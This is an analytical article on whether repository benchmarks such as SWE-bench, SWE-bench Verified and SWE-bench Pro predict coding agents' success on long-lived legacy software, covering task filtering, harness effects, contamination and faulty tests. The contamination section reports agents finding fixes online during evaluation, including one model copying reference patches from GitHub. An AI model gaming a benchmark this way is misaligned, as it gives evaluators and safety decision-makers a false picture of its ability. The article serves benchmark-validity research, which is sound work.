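# Do coding-agent benchmarks predict performance on messy, long-lived software?

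## What repository benchmarks measure and what old systems demand

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a task. Researchers and companies compare these agents mostly by their scores on repository benchmarks, which are sets of past programming problems from open-source repositories. A repository contains a project's code and the recorded history of its changes. A program grades each attempt by running tests, so scoring takes little effort and is repeatable. Much professional programming, however, consists of maintaining software that organizations have used for years or decades and that few of their staff fully understand. Whether benchmark scores forecast results on such software is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the outcome people care about.

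### One task, from issue to score

Many of these benchmarks follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The researchers chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have more tests. Each task is based on a pull request, a code change submitted for review, that a maintainer accepted years ago. Maintainers are the people who can accept or reject changes to a project.

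One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user filed an issue, a public ticket for a bug or request, reporting that a Sphinx extension formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The issue named the code the user suspected and gave steps to reproduce the error. A model attempting the task gets the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from just before the human fix. It does not get the fix, called the reference patch, or the tests that came with it. The model must write its own patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

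The grading program restores the snapshot, installs the software, adds the hidden test files, applies the model's patch and runs the two lists of tests that decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the correct change and pass after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch regressions, where a patch breaks behaviour that worked before. On the Sphinx task, a small model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. The task counted as unsolved because the code failed a hidden test with the setting off.

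For a benchmark of N tasks, let rᵢ be 1 if the patch for task i applies and passes every test on both lists, and 0 otherwise. The resolution rate is then

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

and leaderboards give it as a percentage. There is no partial credit: a patch that cures the bug and breaks one older test adds as much to R as an empty file. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023, or about 45 of them.

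The median SWE-bench task is small. Its issue text is 140 words long, and its reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of about 400,000 lines. One fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests check the result. Most recent scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clarity and fair tests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the annotators estimated an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Those estimates may be low. The evaluation group METR timed engineers on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to correct the other estimates.

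The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request touched, so a regression elsewhere in the repository doesn't lower the agent's score. The tests are also all based on one human solution. In *Position*, a June 2026 paper arguing that coding benchmarks measure the wrong thing, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues object that such tests penalize equally good solutions with a different structure. The objection is fair, but Jimenez and colleagues partly addressed the problem in SWE-bench by excluding tasks whose tests call functions or classes created by the reference patch, since no one could guess those names from the issue.

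### The harness around the model

A language model cannot open a file by itself. The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, context and control loop. One widely used harness, mini-swe-agent, is very simple. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) describes its loop, in which the model reasons about the next step and writes one or more shell commands, and the harness runs them in an isolated environment and returns the output. In *You don't need long context* (2026), which uses the same harness, a run ends when the agent submits its patch for grading. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, sketches a minimal working harness in about 90 lines of Python. It consists of the loop, four tools (run a command, read a file, write a file, search and replace), a search for the project's instruction files, and a routine that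 shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

Even a bare harness sets limits, such as a cap on steps, that affect the score. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* counted 3,068 unsuccessful runs with MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent submitted a wrong patch in 2,075 of them and ran out of steps in 820.

Researchers disagree about how well using the same harness for every model isolates the models' ability. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses mini-swe-agent on the ground that it has no hand-made tools or prompts that would favour one model. *Harness Engineering* conjectures that a minimal harness would match mini-swe-agent's scores, and that higher scores would depend mainly on the model. Gorinova and colleagues point to the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness.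 They add that a model trained on particular tool conventions may suit one harness and not another, so giving every model the same minimal harness may not be neutral either.

All of them work at Tessl and have built their own harness, so they have an interest in concluding that harnesses matter. Still, the leaderboard figures are public and the spread is too wide to be noise. The effect is probably smaller on repository tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the paper cites swings of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Brand and Denain add that a harness tuned to a benchmark may lose its advantage on other work. A score therefore applies to a model and a harness together, and a company that runs the same model in a different harness is using a combination that the score doesn't cover.

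### Features of a long-lived system

A legacy system is software still in use after years of change, often written in old languages, with few tests and lost knowledge of how it works. Size is its most obvious feature but distinguishes it least from the benchmarks, since the average SWE-bench codebase already has 438,000 lines. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) quotes a 1994 estimate of 35 million lines for the average Fortune 100 company, about 80 times more, but that covers all of a company's software rather than one system. A more telling figure in the same compilation is that maintainers spend about half their time working out what the existing code does. A good issue report that names the suspect function removes part of that work.

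Old systems also mix languages and build tools. *Increasing costs of legacy system maintenance* (Sommerville, 2008) lists parts written by different teams in different styles, some in languages few people still know. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2023 that critical federal systems ran on outdated languages and unsupported hardware. It had earlier found some with components at least 50 years old. SWE-bench is all Python, and according to its website each task comes in a container with the project already installed, whereas just getting an old mixed system to build can take the first day.

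Having few tests makes it harder both for an agent to check its work and for an evaluator to grade it. Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that separates a right answer from a wrong one, because SWE-bench excluded candidate tasks that had none. In a system with few tests, an agent's change can pass all of them and still break something important, such as payroll, and the evaluator has no better way to notice than the agent did.

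Old systems also follow rules that no one wrote down. Sommerville describes documentation so poor that the source code is the only record, and cases where even the source has been lost and only the running program remains. A rounding step in a billing program may look like a bug but be required by a contract. These systems also depend on outside services and on data files with incompatible structures, connected ad hoc. A change can work in a container and fail on the first record that a partner's computer sends in the old format.

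Old systems differ most from the benchmarks in that they undergo a long series of changes, each building on the last. GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981) mentions one application that had been modified 158 times. SWE-bench resets the repository before every task, so an agent never has to deal with the effects of a shortcut it took earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 2% chance of leaving a hidden fault, independently of the others. The chance that 158 changes leave none is 0.98 to the power of 158, or about 4%.

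Few systems have all of these features in full. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, surveyed Norwegian organizations in 2013 and found that their main systems were 5.8 years old on average, with only 12% older than ten years. Fifty-year-old mainframe programs are often important, but they are extreme cases.

### Maintenance's share of software cost

Estimates usually put maintenance at 60 to 80 percent of the cost of software. Koskinen's table of published figures runs from just over 50 percent to more than 90, partly because the entries measure different things, such as staff time or the whole information-systems budget. He cites two sources for the figure above 90 percent, a 1990 trade-magazine article and Erlikh's *Leveraging legacy system dollars for e-business* (2000). Erlikh worked at Relativity Technologies, and the abstract of the 2000 article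 promotes that company's product for converting legacy systems.

Much of the literature on software maintenance goes back to two surveys that Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson led in the late 1970s. The abstract of *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, their 1978 paper on 69 organizations, opens with "rough estimates" of maintenance's share of the work that run as high as 75 to 80 percent. That well-known figure was a guess, and the survey itself found about half. According to the results GAO reprinted in 1981, 48.0% of labour hours went to maintenance and enhancement, and 46.1% to new development. *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, a DZone article that the programmer Jim Bird based on their 1980 book, reports that the larger survey, of 487 organizations, also found about half.

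Later figures depend heavily on which work is counted in the total. In Norway in 2013, Veld and Krogstie found that maintenance took 41% of all work in computing departments, but 73% when they excluded operations, user support and similar work. In its own inquiry, GAO found that maintenance took 53% of programmers' time based on questionnaires and 66% based on visits to 15 sites. GAO suspected that some agencies had recorded changes requested by users as new development.

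There is also evidence that maintenance averages less than half of total cost. Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), an analysis of IBM mainframe software, estimates that an average application costs 0.81 times as much to maintain as to develop. Most applications are retired early, but among those under maintenance at any given moment, 51% have already cost more than five times as much to maintain as to build, which puts maintenance above 83% of their total cost. The estimate assumes that maintenance costs the same every year, which its author concedes is a weakness. Still, it explains how both figures can be roughly right: about half for software in general, and four fifths or more for many of the systems that survive to be old. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) says that US agencies typically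 report spending about 80% of more than $100 billion a year on operating and maintaining existing technology, but that includes hardware and daily operations.

SWE-bench Verified also consists mostly of bug fixes, which account for a minority of maintenance work. In the survey of 487 organizations, corrections took 21.7% of maintenance effort and enhancements for customers took 41.8%. According to an Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain, 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes.

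### Order, level and trend

Gorinova and colleagues sort the feedback on an agent's work by how fast it arrives. Inner-loop signals, such as tests and compiler errors, take seconds or minutes and concern a single change. Middle-loop signals, which include reviewers' requests and checks for duplicated code, take minutes to hours. Outer-loop signals take days or weeks and show whether maintainers accept the change, whether someone later reverts it, and whether it causes an incident. A resolution rate is an inner-loop signal, but the outcomes that owners of old software care about are outer-loop signals. The paper proposes using outer-loop signals to find out which of the faster ones are reliable, which amounts to testing their predictive validity.

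Benchmark scores might predict three separate things about those outcomes: the order of the models, their level of success, and the trend, or rate of improvement from one model to the next. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Released | Resolution rate on a benchmark | Changes to an old system that last six months without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 50% | 10% |
| B | July | 65% | 14% |
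| C | following January | 80% | 18% |

The benchmark ranks the three models correctly, and the correlation between the columns is exactly 1. But a manager who took C's score at face value would expect four in five of its changes to last, and fewer than one in five does. The benchmark also overstates the rate of improvement, with scores rising 15 points per half-year while success in use rises 4. A straight line through the table would convert one column into the other, but fitting it requires results from the old system, and another company's system might need a different line. On this system, a model that solved every benchmark task would still succeed on only 23% of the real changes, and the benchmark could not show whether later models were better.

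Which of the three matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models needs only the order, although a 22-point spread between harnesses, like the one on Terminal-Bench, would be enough to reverse models ranked next to each other. A company deciding whether to let an agent merge changes without review needs the level. Forecasters need the trend, which they often express in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model should complete at a stated success rate. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can distort any of the three.

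Gorinova and colleagues compare headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with a study of 456,000 pull requests by agents in 61,000 repositories, where maintainers accepted between 35% and 64%, depending on the agent. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from weaker performance, because the tasks and agents differ and maintainers reject working code for many reasons. The gap is still reason enough not to treat the share of benchmark tasks an agent resolves as its success rate in real repositories.

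Several kinds of evidence help answer this question. Audits of benchmarks can show how much leaked answers and faulty tests inflate or depress a score. Expert review shows what share of the patches that pass the tests a maintainer would accept. Controlled experiments on large, old or private code can isolate which features of a system lower an agent's success, and by how much. Randomized studies of developers measure whether access to an agent changes the speed or quality of real work, for the people and tools in the study. Records from companies and open-source projects show what happens to large numbers of agents' changes, but seldom why. Only direct comparisons of scores with results in use, across enough models, can test whether the scores predict those results.

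## How repositories, tasks and requests are selected

A benchmark score measures performance only on the tasks included in the benchmark. Benchmark builders discard nearly all the pull requests they gather, mostly for sensible reasons, but the discarded work has a lot in common with maintaining old systems.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from 12 of the projects behind the 100 most downloaded Python packages in August 2023. Those projects had 93,139 pull requests, and the researchers kept the merged ones that resolved a named issue and edited a test file. They then installed the code for each remaining pull request and ran its tests before and after the human fix, keeping a task only if everything ran and at least one test went from failing to passing.

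Ten months later, OpenAI added human screening, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task on how clear the issue was and how fair the tests were, and OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection. From the remaining tasks, it kept as many of the longer ones as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

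| Step | Left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the 12 projects | 93,139 | |
| Merged, linked to an issue, edits tests | 11,407 | 12% |
| Installs, runs, has a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 20% |
| Random sample for human review | 1,699 | 74% |
| No serious objection from any reviewer | about 539 | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93% |

Leaving aside the two steps that involved random sampling, about 8 pull requests in every 1,000 met all the conditions.

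Pull requests from some projects passed the filters much more often than those from others. Django, a framework for building websites, had 18% of the pull requests but supplied 850 of the SWE-bench tasks, or 37%. Brand and Denain put its share of SWE-bench Verified at nearly half. The plotting library matplotlib had almost as many pull requests as Django but supplied only 184 tasks. The most likely explanation is that Django's contributors link their changes to tickets and tests more consistently, which the filters select for.

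The tasks that remain are short. The median SWE-bench patch changes about 15 lines, and reviewers estimated that the median Verified task would take an engineer between 15 minutes and an hour. Brand and Denain found that fixes for tasks in that range change 14 lines on average, while fixes for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes change only 5. Reviewers estimated more than four hours for only three of the 500 Verified tasks.

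Human screening made this worse, although OpenAI tried to prevent it. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the 1,699 tasks (about 377) would take more than an hour, but only 45 of those are in the final set. If OpenAI did keep every long task that passed, then about 12% of the long tasks passed review, compared with 37% of the short ones. Reviewers have more to object to in a long task because the issue can leave out more behaviour and there are more ways to write a correct solution that the tests reject.

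### What each filter removes

SWE-bench's published counts combine several selection conditions in one step. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports separate counts for most of them. Its collection is much larger, covers 20 programming languages and is intended mainly for training agents.

| Filter | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
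| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Installs, runs, has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same result in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Seven in ten pull requests fail the first filter because they change no tests. In a legacy system with few tests, nearly every change would fail it. Nine in ten of the rest have no linked issue, so the collection leaves out changes that someone agreed on in a meeting or knew were needed.

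The requirement that software install and run removes about four in five of the repositories that reach that step, the largest share removed at any step. Badertdinov and colleagues gave an agent one attempt at setting up each project. Common causes of failure included incompatible versions of compilers and other tools, missing system libraries, and private package stores that require a password. They also accept only software that runs in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services, an external database or a message queue. Many of the failures were due to the agent rather than the software, though. On 103 tasks that people had already managed to install, the agent's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 63% with ten.

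Older code is also harder to run, because installers usually fetch the newest version of any package whose version the project didn't fix, and that version may break the code. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, avoided this by building a package server that offered only the versions available on the date of the snapshot. This works only where a public archive has kept the old packages, so it can't help with, for example, a compiler that the vendor withdrew in the 1990s.

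Some collections exclude neglected software on purpose. *daVinci-Env* (2026) leaves out new and unmaintained projects as "unlikely to reflect real-world software engineering practice", although some neglected software, such as old payroll systems, is still in use. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a November collection devoted to less common languages, still requires repositories to have ten stars on GitHub and an update since the start of the year. It also drops pull requests linked to several issues, so that each task has one clear purpose. SWE-bench kept such pull requests and joined the texts of their issues together.

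A project with few tests is also likely to have poor instructions and be awkward to install, so a system with several features of legacy software can be removed for any of several reasons. Age alone doesn't keep a project out. Django passes the filters and has been public since 2005. But the old projects that pass are ones that volunteers have kept in good order.

It is hard to measure how much this raises scores. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,319 newer issues from 93 popular Python projects, without human screening. Under the same settings, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks. It resolved 22.96% of the new tasks from the eight projects that were also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from the other projects, so the choice of projects explains about 4 points of the 24-point gap.

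Most of the gap must come from the tasks. Nobody had reviewed the new ones to remove unfair tests, their median patch was longer, at 24 lines, and their answers were less likely to be in the training data. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Patch size clearly mattered for that agent, which resolved 48% of tasks whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch touched three or more files or exceeded a hundred lines. Later models will have raised these rates.

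### Filters that fairness requires

Some of these filters can't simply be dropped, because they remove tasks that would lower every score without measuring ability. For example, one SWE-bench issue reports that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning in the exact words contributors chose while discussing the fix. The issue doesn't mention the warning, so almost no one could pass.

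OpenAI found that GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise comes from the shift towards shorter tasks. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes faulty tests that the reviewers missed.

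This method also needs a fail-to-pass test, because without one an empty patch would count as a solution. It needs repeated runs because if a test passes and fails at random, an agent's result depends on luck. Repositories must have open licences for legal reasons.

Other filters save money or effort. Badertdinov and colleagues set their thresholds for stars and closed issues to reduce computing costs, because about 20% of the repositories supply 80% of the tasks. More installation attempts, or support for environments with several containers, would recover some of what such filters exclude. The rule that one objection removes a task could also be loosened, and OpenAI calls its own filtering "likely to be overzealous".

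Pull requests without linked issues are harder to turn into tasks because they lack a ready-made problem statement. Badertdinov and colleagues produced more than 120,000 extra tasks from such pull requests by having a model write the statement from the pull request and its patch. When they tried the method on 509 pull requests with known problem statements, 23% of the generated statements gave away some detail of the implementation. Unclear tasks can also be repaired instead of discarded. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, people added requirements and the names that the tests use, which gives the agent a better specification than most maintainers get.

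### What benchmarks record about their tasks

If benchmarks recorded the relevant features of each task, a company could look up the results for the tasks most like its own. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks record these features. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In October 2026, the researchers selected the nine coding benchmarks that appear in the developers' reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

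It is hard to tell what ability most of the nine benchmarks measure. Eight have enough documentation to judge, but the documentation explicitly states what is measured only for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. The researchers had to infer what the other six measure from their tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate as a main result.

Seven benchmarks had enough public data to count each task's attributes. Six name the repository, four give the programming language, and only two include any measure of difficulty. Terminal-Bench includes an estimate of how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro only marks some tasks as hard. Task categories are common but differ between benchmarks. None of the attributes the paper discusses describes the age of the code, the quality of its tests, the state of its documentation or the number of outside services it needs.

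Berndt and colleagues call their study preliminary and don't conclude that any benchmark is invalid. Some of the missing attributes can be recovered, since anyone who knows a repository's name can look up its age and size. Someone would have to do that before breaking down a published score by the features that matter for legacy systems, and the breakdown wouldn't help if the benchmark had no tasks of the relevant kind. DeepSWE avoids much of SWE-bench's selection process by having people write tasks from scratch, but it also draws on active open-source projects.

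### Short requests in place of issue reports

Selection also affects the wording of the request. Issues that pass screening are carefully written for strangers, while a developer typing to an assistant may write only that something crashes on empty input. In *Saving SWE-bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang tested this difference by rewriting benchmark tasks as user-style requests, using patterns from developers' real interactions. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that those rewrites changed several properties of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the scores. Their own experiment varies each property separately.

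Kim and colleagues compared 718 requests from recorded coding sessions with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the session requests, 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with an extra such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to sort the information in 381 of the benchmark statements by type, remove some types and rewrite what remained in a casual style. They did not change the code, the reference patches or the tests.

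All seven models tested resolved fewer tasks when given the realistic requests. The share resolved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the seven, went from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for new features. In a further test on four of the models, neither casual wording alone nor removing the steps to reproduce a bug made a consistent difference. Removing the description of how the software should behave lowered the share of bug fixes resolved by 8 points.

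That last result may mean that agents are worse at working out what a user wants, or that the short request no longer determines which behaviour the hidden tests check for. In the second case, the experiment has reintroduced the unfairness that OpenAI's reviewers had removed. Probably both are true. In practice an agent could ask the user, but the experiment allowed no questions. The 381 tasks also came from the third or so of issues that contained every type of information, so shortening their requests removed more information than it would from the average task. The models tested did not include the leading models of August 2026 or today's leading models. Benchmarks built from real coding sessions, such as Meta's, avoid artificial rewriting, but the wording of their requests varies along with the task.

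### Effects on the ranking of models

A defender of the benchmarks can grant all this and reply that selection makes the tasks less realistic without changing which model is best. Whether that holds depends on how the models differ across kinds of task. Suppose a fraction wₖ of the tasks is of kind k, and models A and B resolve shares aₖ and bₖ of that kind. The gap between their scores is

A − B = Σ wₖ (aₖ − bₖ)

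Filtering changes how much each kind of work counts toward the benchmark score, and it excludes some kinds entirely. It doesn't change the ranking of two agents if agent A does better than agent B on every kind of work, including the kinds that were filtered out.

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models on 60 tasks in each of five languages, which gives a rough idea of how much one model's lead over another can vary by language. Claude Opus 4.5 led GLM 4.7 by 8.9 points in Python but trailed it by 2.2 in Go. A mix of Python and Go tasks would have to be more than 80% Go for GLM 4.7 to lead. With only 60 tasks per language, the small deficit in Go could be chance, but the large lead in Python clearly didn't carry over to Go.

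The rewritten requests changed the ranking slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second and the other six models kept their relative order, so the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.89. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, one of the models it overtook. They put the shift at 3.7 points, but their results table implies 1.5. The two models finished half a point apart.

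The ranking at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard may not reflect real differences between submissions. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores with each of the 12 projects counting equally, which cuts Django's weight from nearly a half to a twelfth. Many of the gaps between submissions changed, and most pairs in the top ten were too close to rank reliably. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of neighbouring entries near the top and found no statistically significant difference within any pair.

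The defender's reply is therefore reasonable for models whose scores are far apart, as long as the work resembles what the benchmarks sample. It is much weaker for choosing between two leading models, because a different mix of projects or a shorter request can reverse their ranking. These comparisons provide no evidence about code without tests or systems spread over several machines, because they all reuse tasks that had already passed the filters.

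## Leaked solutions and faulty tests

A score can also misstate how well an agent does on the benchmark's own tasks. An agent may pass because its model was trained on the solution, or fail because the hidden tests require something the issue doesn't mention. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for both reasons and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later.

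### How solutions leak

Companies train language models on public code, which is also the source of most repository benchmarks. For a Django bug fixed in 2019, the training data may include the issue, the discussion, the fix, its tests and the release notes. If the bug became a SWE-bench task, the data may also include the benchmark's own files.

An agent can also look up the answer while it works. The containers for SWE-bench, and later for SWE-bench Pro, at first included the project's later commit history, which contained the fix. Some agents found the answer online instead. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied reference patches word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved make up almost 16% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

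Strictly speaking, contamination means that a solution was in the model's training data, so it doesn't include looking up an answer during the test. Evaluators can prevent lookups by deleting the repository's later history and cutting off the network, but they can't remove a solution from a trained model.

### Detecting contamination

AI developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for knowledge that a model couldn't have got from the task. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 70% of those whose issue text contained no file path or import statement. On tasks from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas, no model got much more than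 half right.

A model could do well on that test without having seen the task, because anyone who knows Django can often guess where a bug is. The researchers therefore also showed models only the code just before a fix and asked them to continue it. The share of tasks on which a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Many fixes are only a few lines long, so some of these matches are probably luck.

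Comparing old tasks with new ones helps with both problems. Liang and colleagues removed functions from a file and had models rewrite them from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the models' five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) also occurred in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on mostly newer issues from the same projects. General familiarity with the projects would have helped on both sets, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

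Those models are now old, but tests on later ones gave similar results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated test in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to get three other models to reveal details they remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the issue and the fix. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

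In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how often models have already been exposed to benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for details they hadn't yet shown it. Every model they tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could have guessed. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess.

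A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, so Chen and colleagues tested how much scores changed when they disguised the repositories. They renamed files, classes and functions, rearranged and rewrote the code near the bug, and reworded the issue, while keeping the software's behaviour the same. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen because they showed strong signs of leakage. Renaming the files, classes and functions caused most of the drop in scores.

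The fall on SWE-bench Verified may have happened because the new names were confusing, since Django's "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A fall in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so this check could easily have missed a real effect.

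The disguised score is probably the better guide for someone who maintains a private legacy system, because the model has seen neither its fixes nor its names. This holds whether the models did worse for lack of remembered fixes or just familiar names. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest of the models, had the smallest drop in score, but it needed about twice as many steps to navigate the code.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

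The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the issue didn't describe, and another 5.1% had other faults.

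One task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is to show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the agent sees only one.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover 362 of the 500.

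Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue doesn't mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on September 1, 2026, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. If Vals AI used the original tests, the agent must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The agent may have recalled the missing details or inferred them from each project's conventions, and the score doesn't show which.

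OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. That is convincing for roughly the top 15 points of the scale. But models have also improved a great deal on tasks newer than their training data, so memorization doesn't explain the whole rise from 2% in 2023.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. OpenAI recommended it in February because contamination seemed rarer there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. GPT-5 led at first with 23.3%, according to Scale Labs, which is part of the company that built the benchmark. In June, R&D World (2026) collected later scores from the developers' own reports.

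| Model | Score on the public tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic |

Better models account for only part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale ran GPT-5 in a standard harness, while developers use their own. Morph, a software vendor, estimates that the developers' harnesses add 15 to 30 points.

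In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the broken share of the benchmark as about 30%.

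The audit sorts the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests check and that no one could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts describe the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

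The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

OpenAI, which uses coding benchmark scores in safety decisions, retracted its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

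Agents can pass some broken tasks. The agent that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56. Some of these passes may be wrong patches that weak tests did not detect, and others may be correct patches that happened to match what a strict test required.

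### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

Leaked solutions and low-coverage tests raise benchmark scores, while overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts lower them. Two experiments on SWE-bench Verified show that both effects are large.

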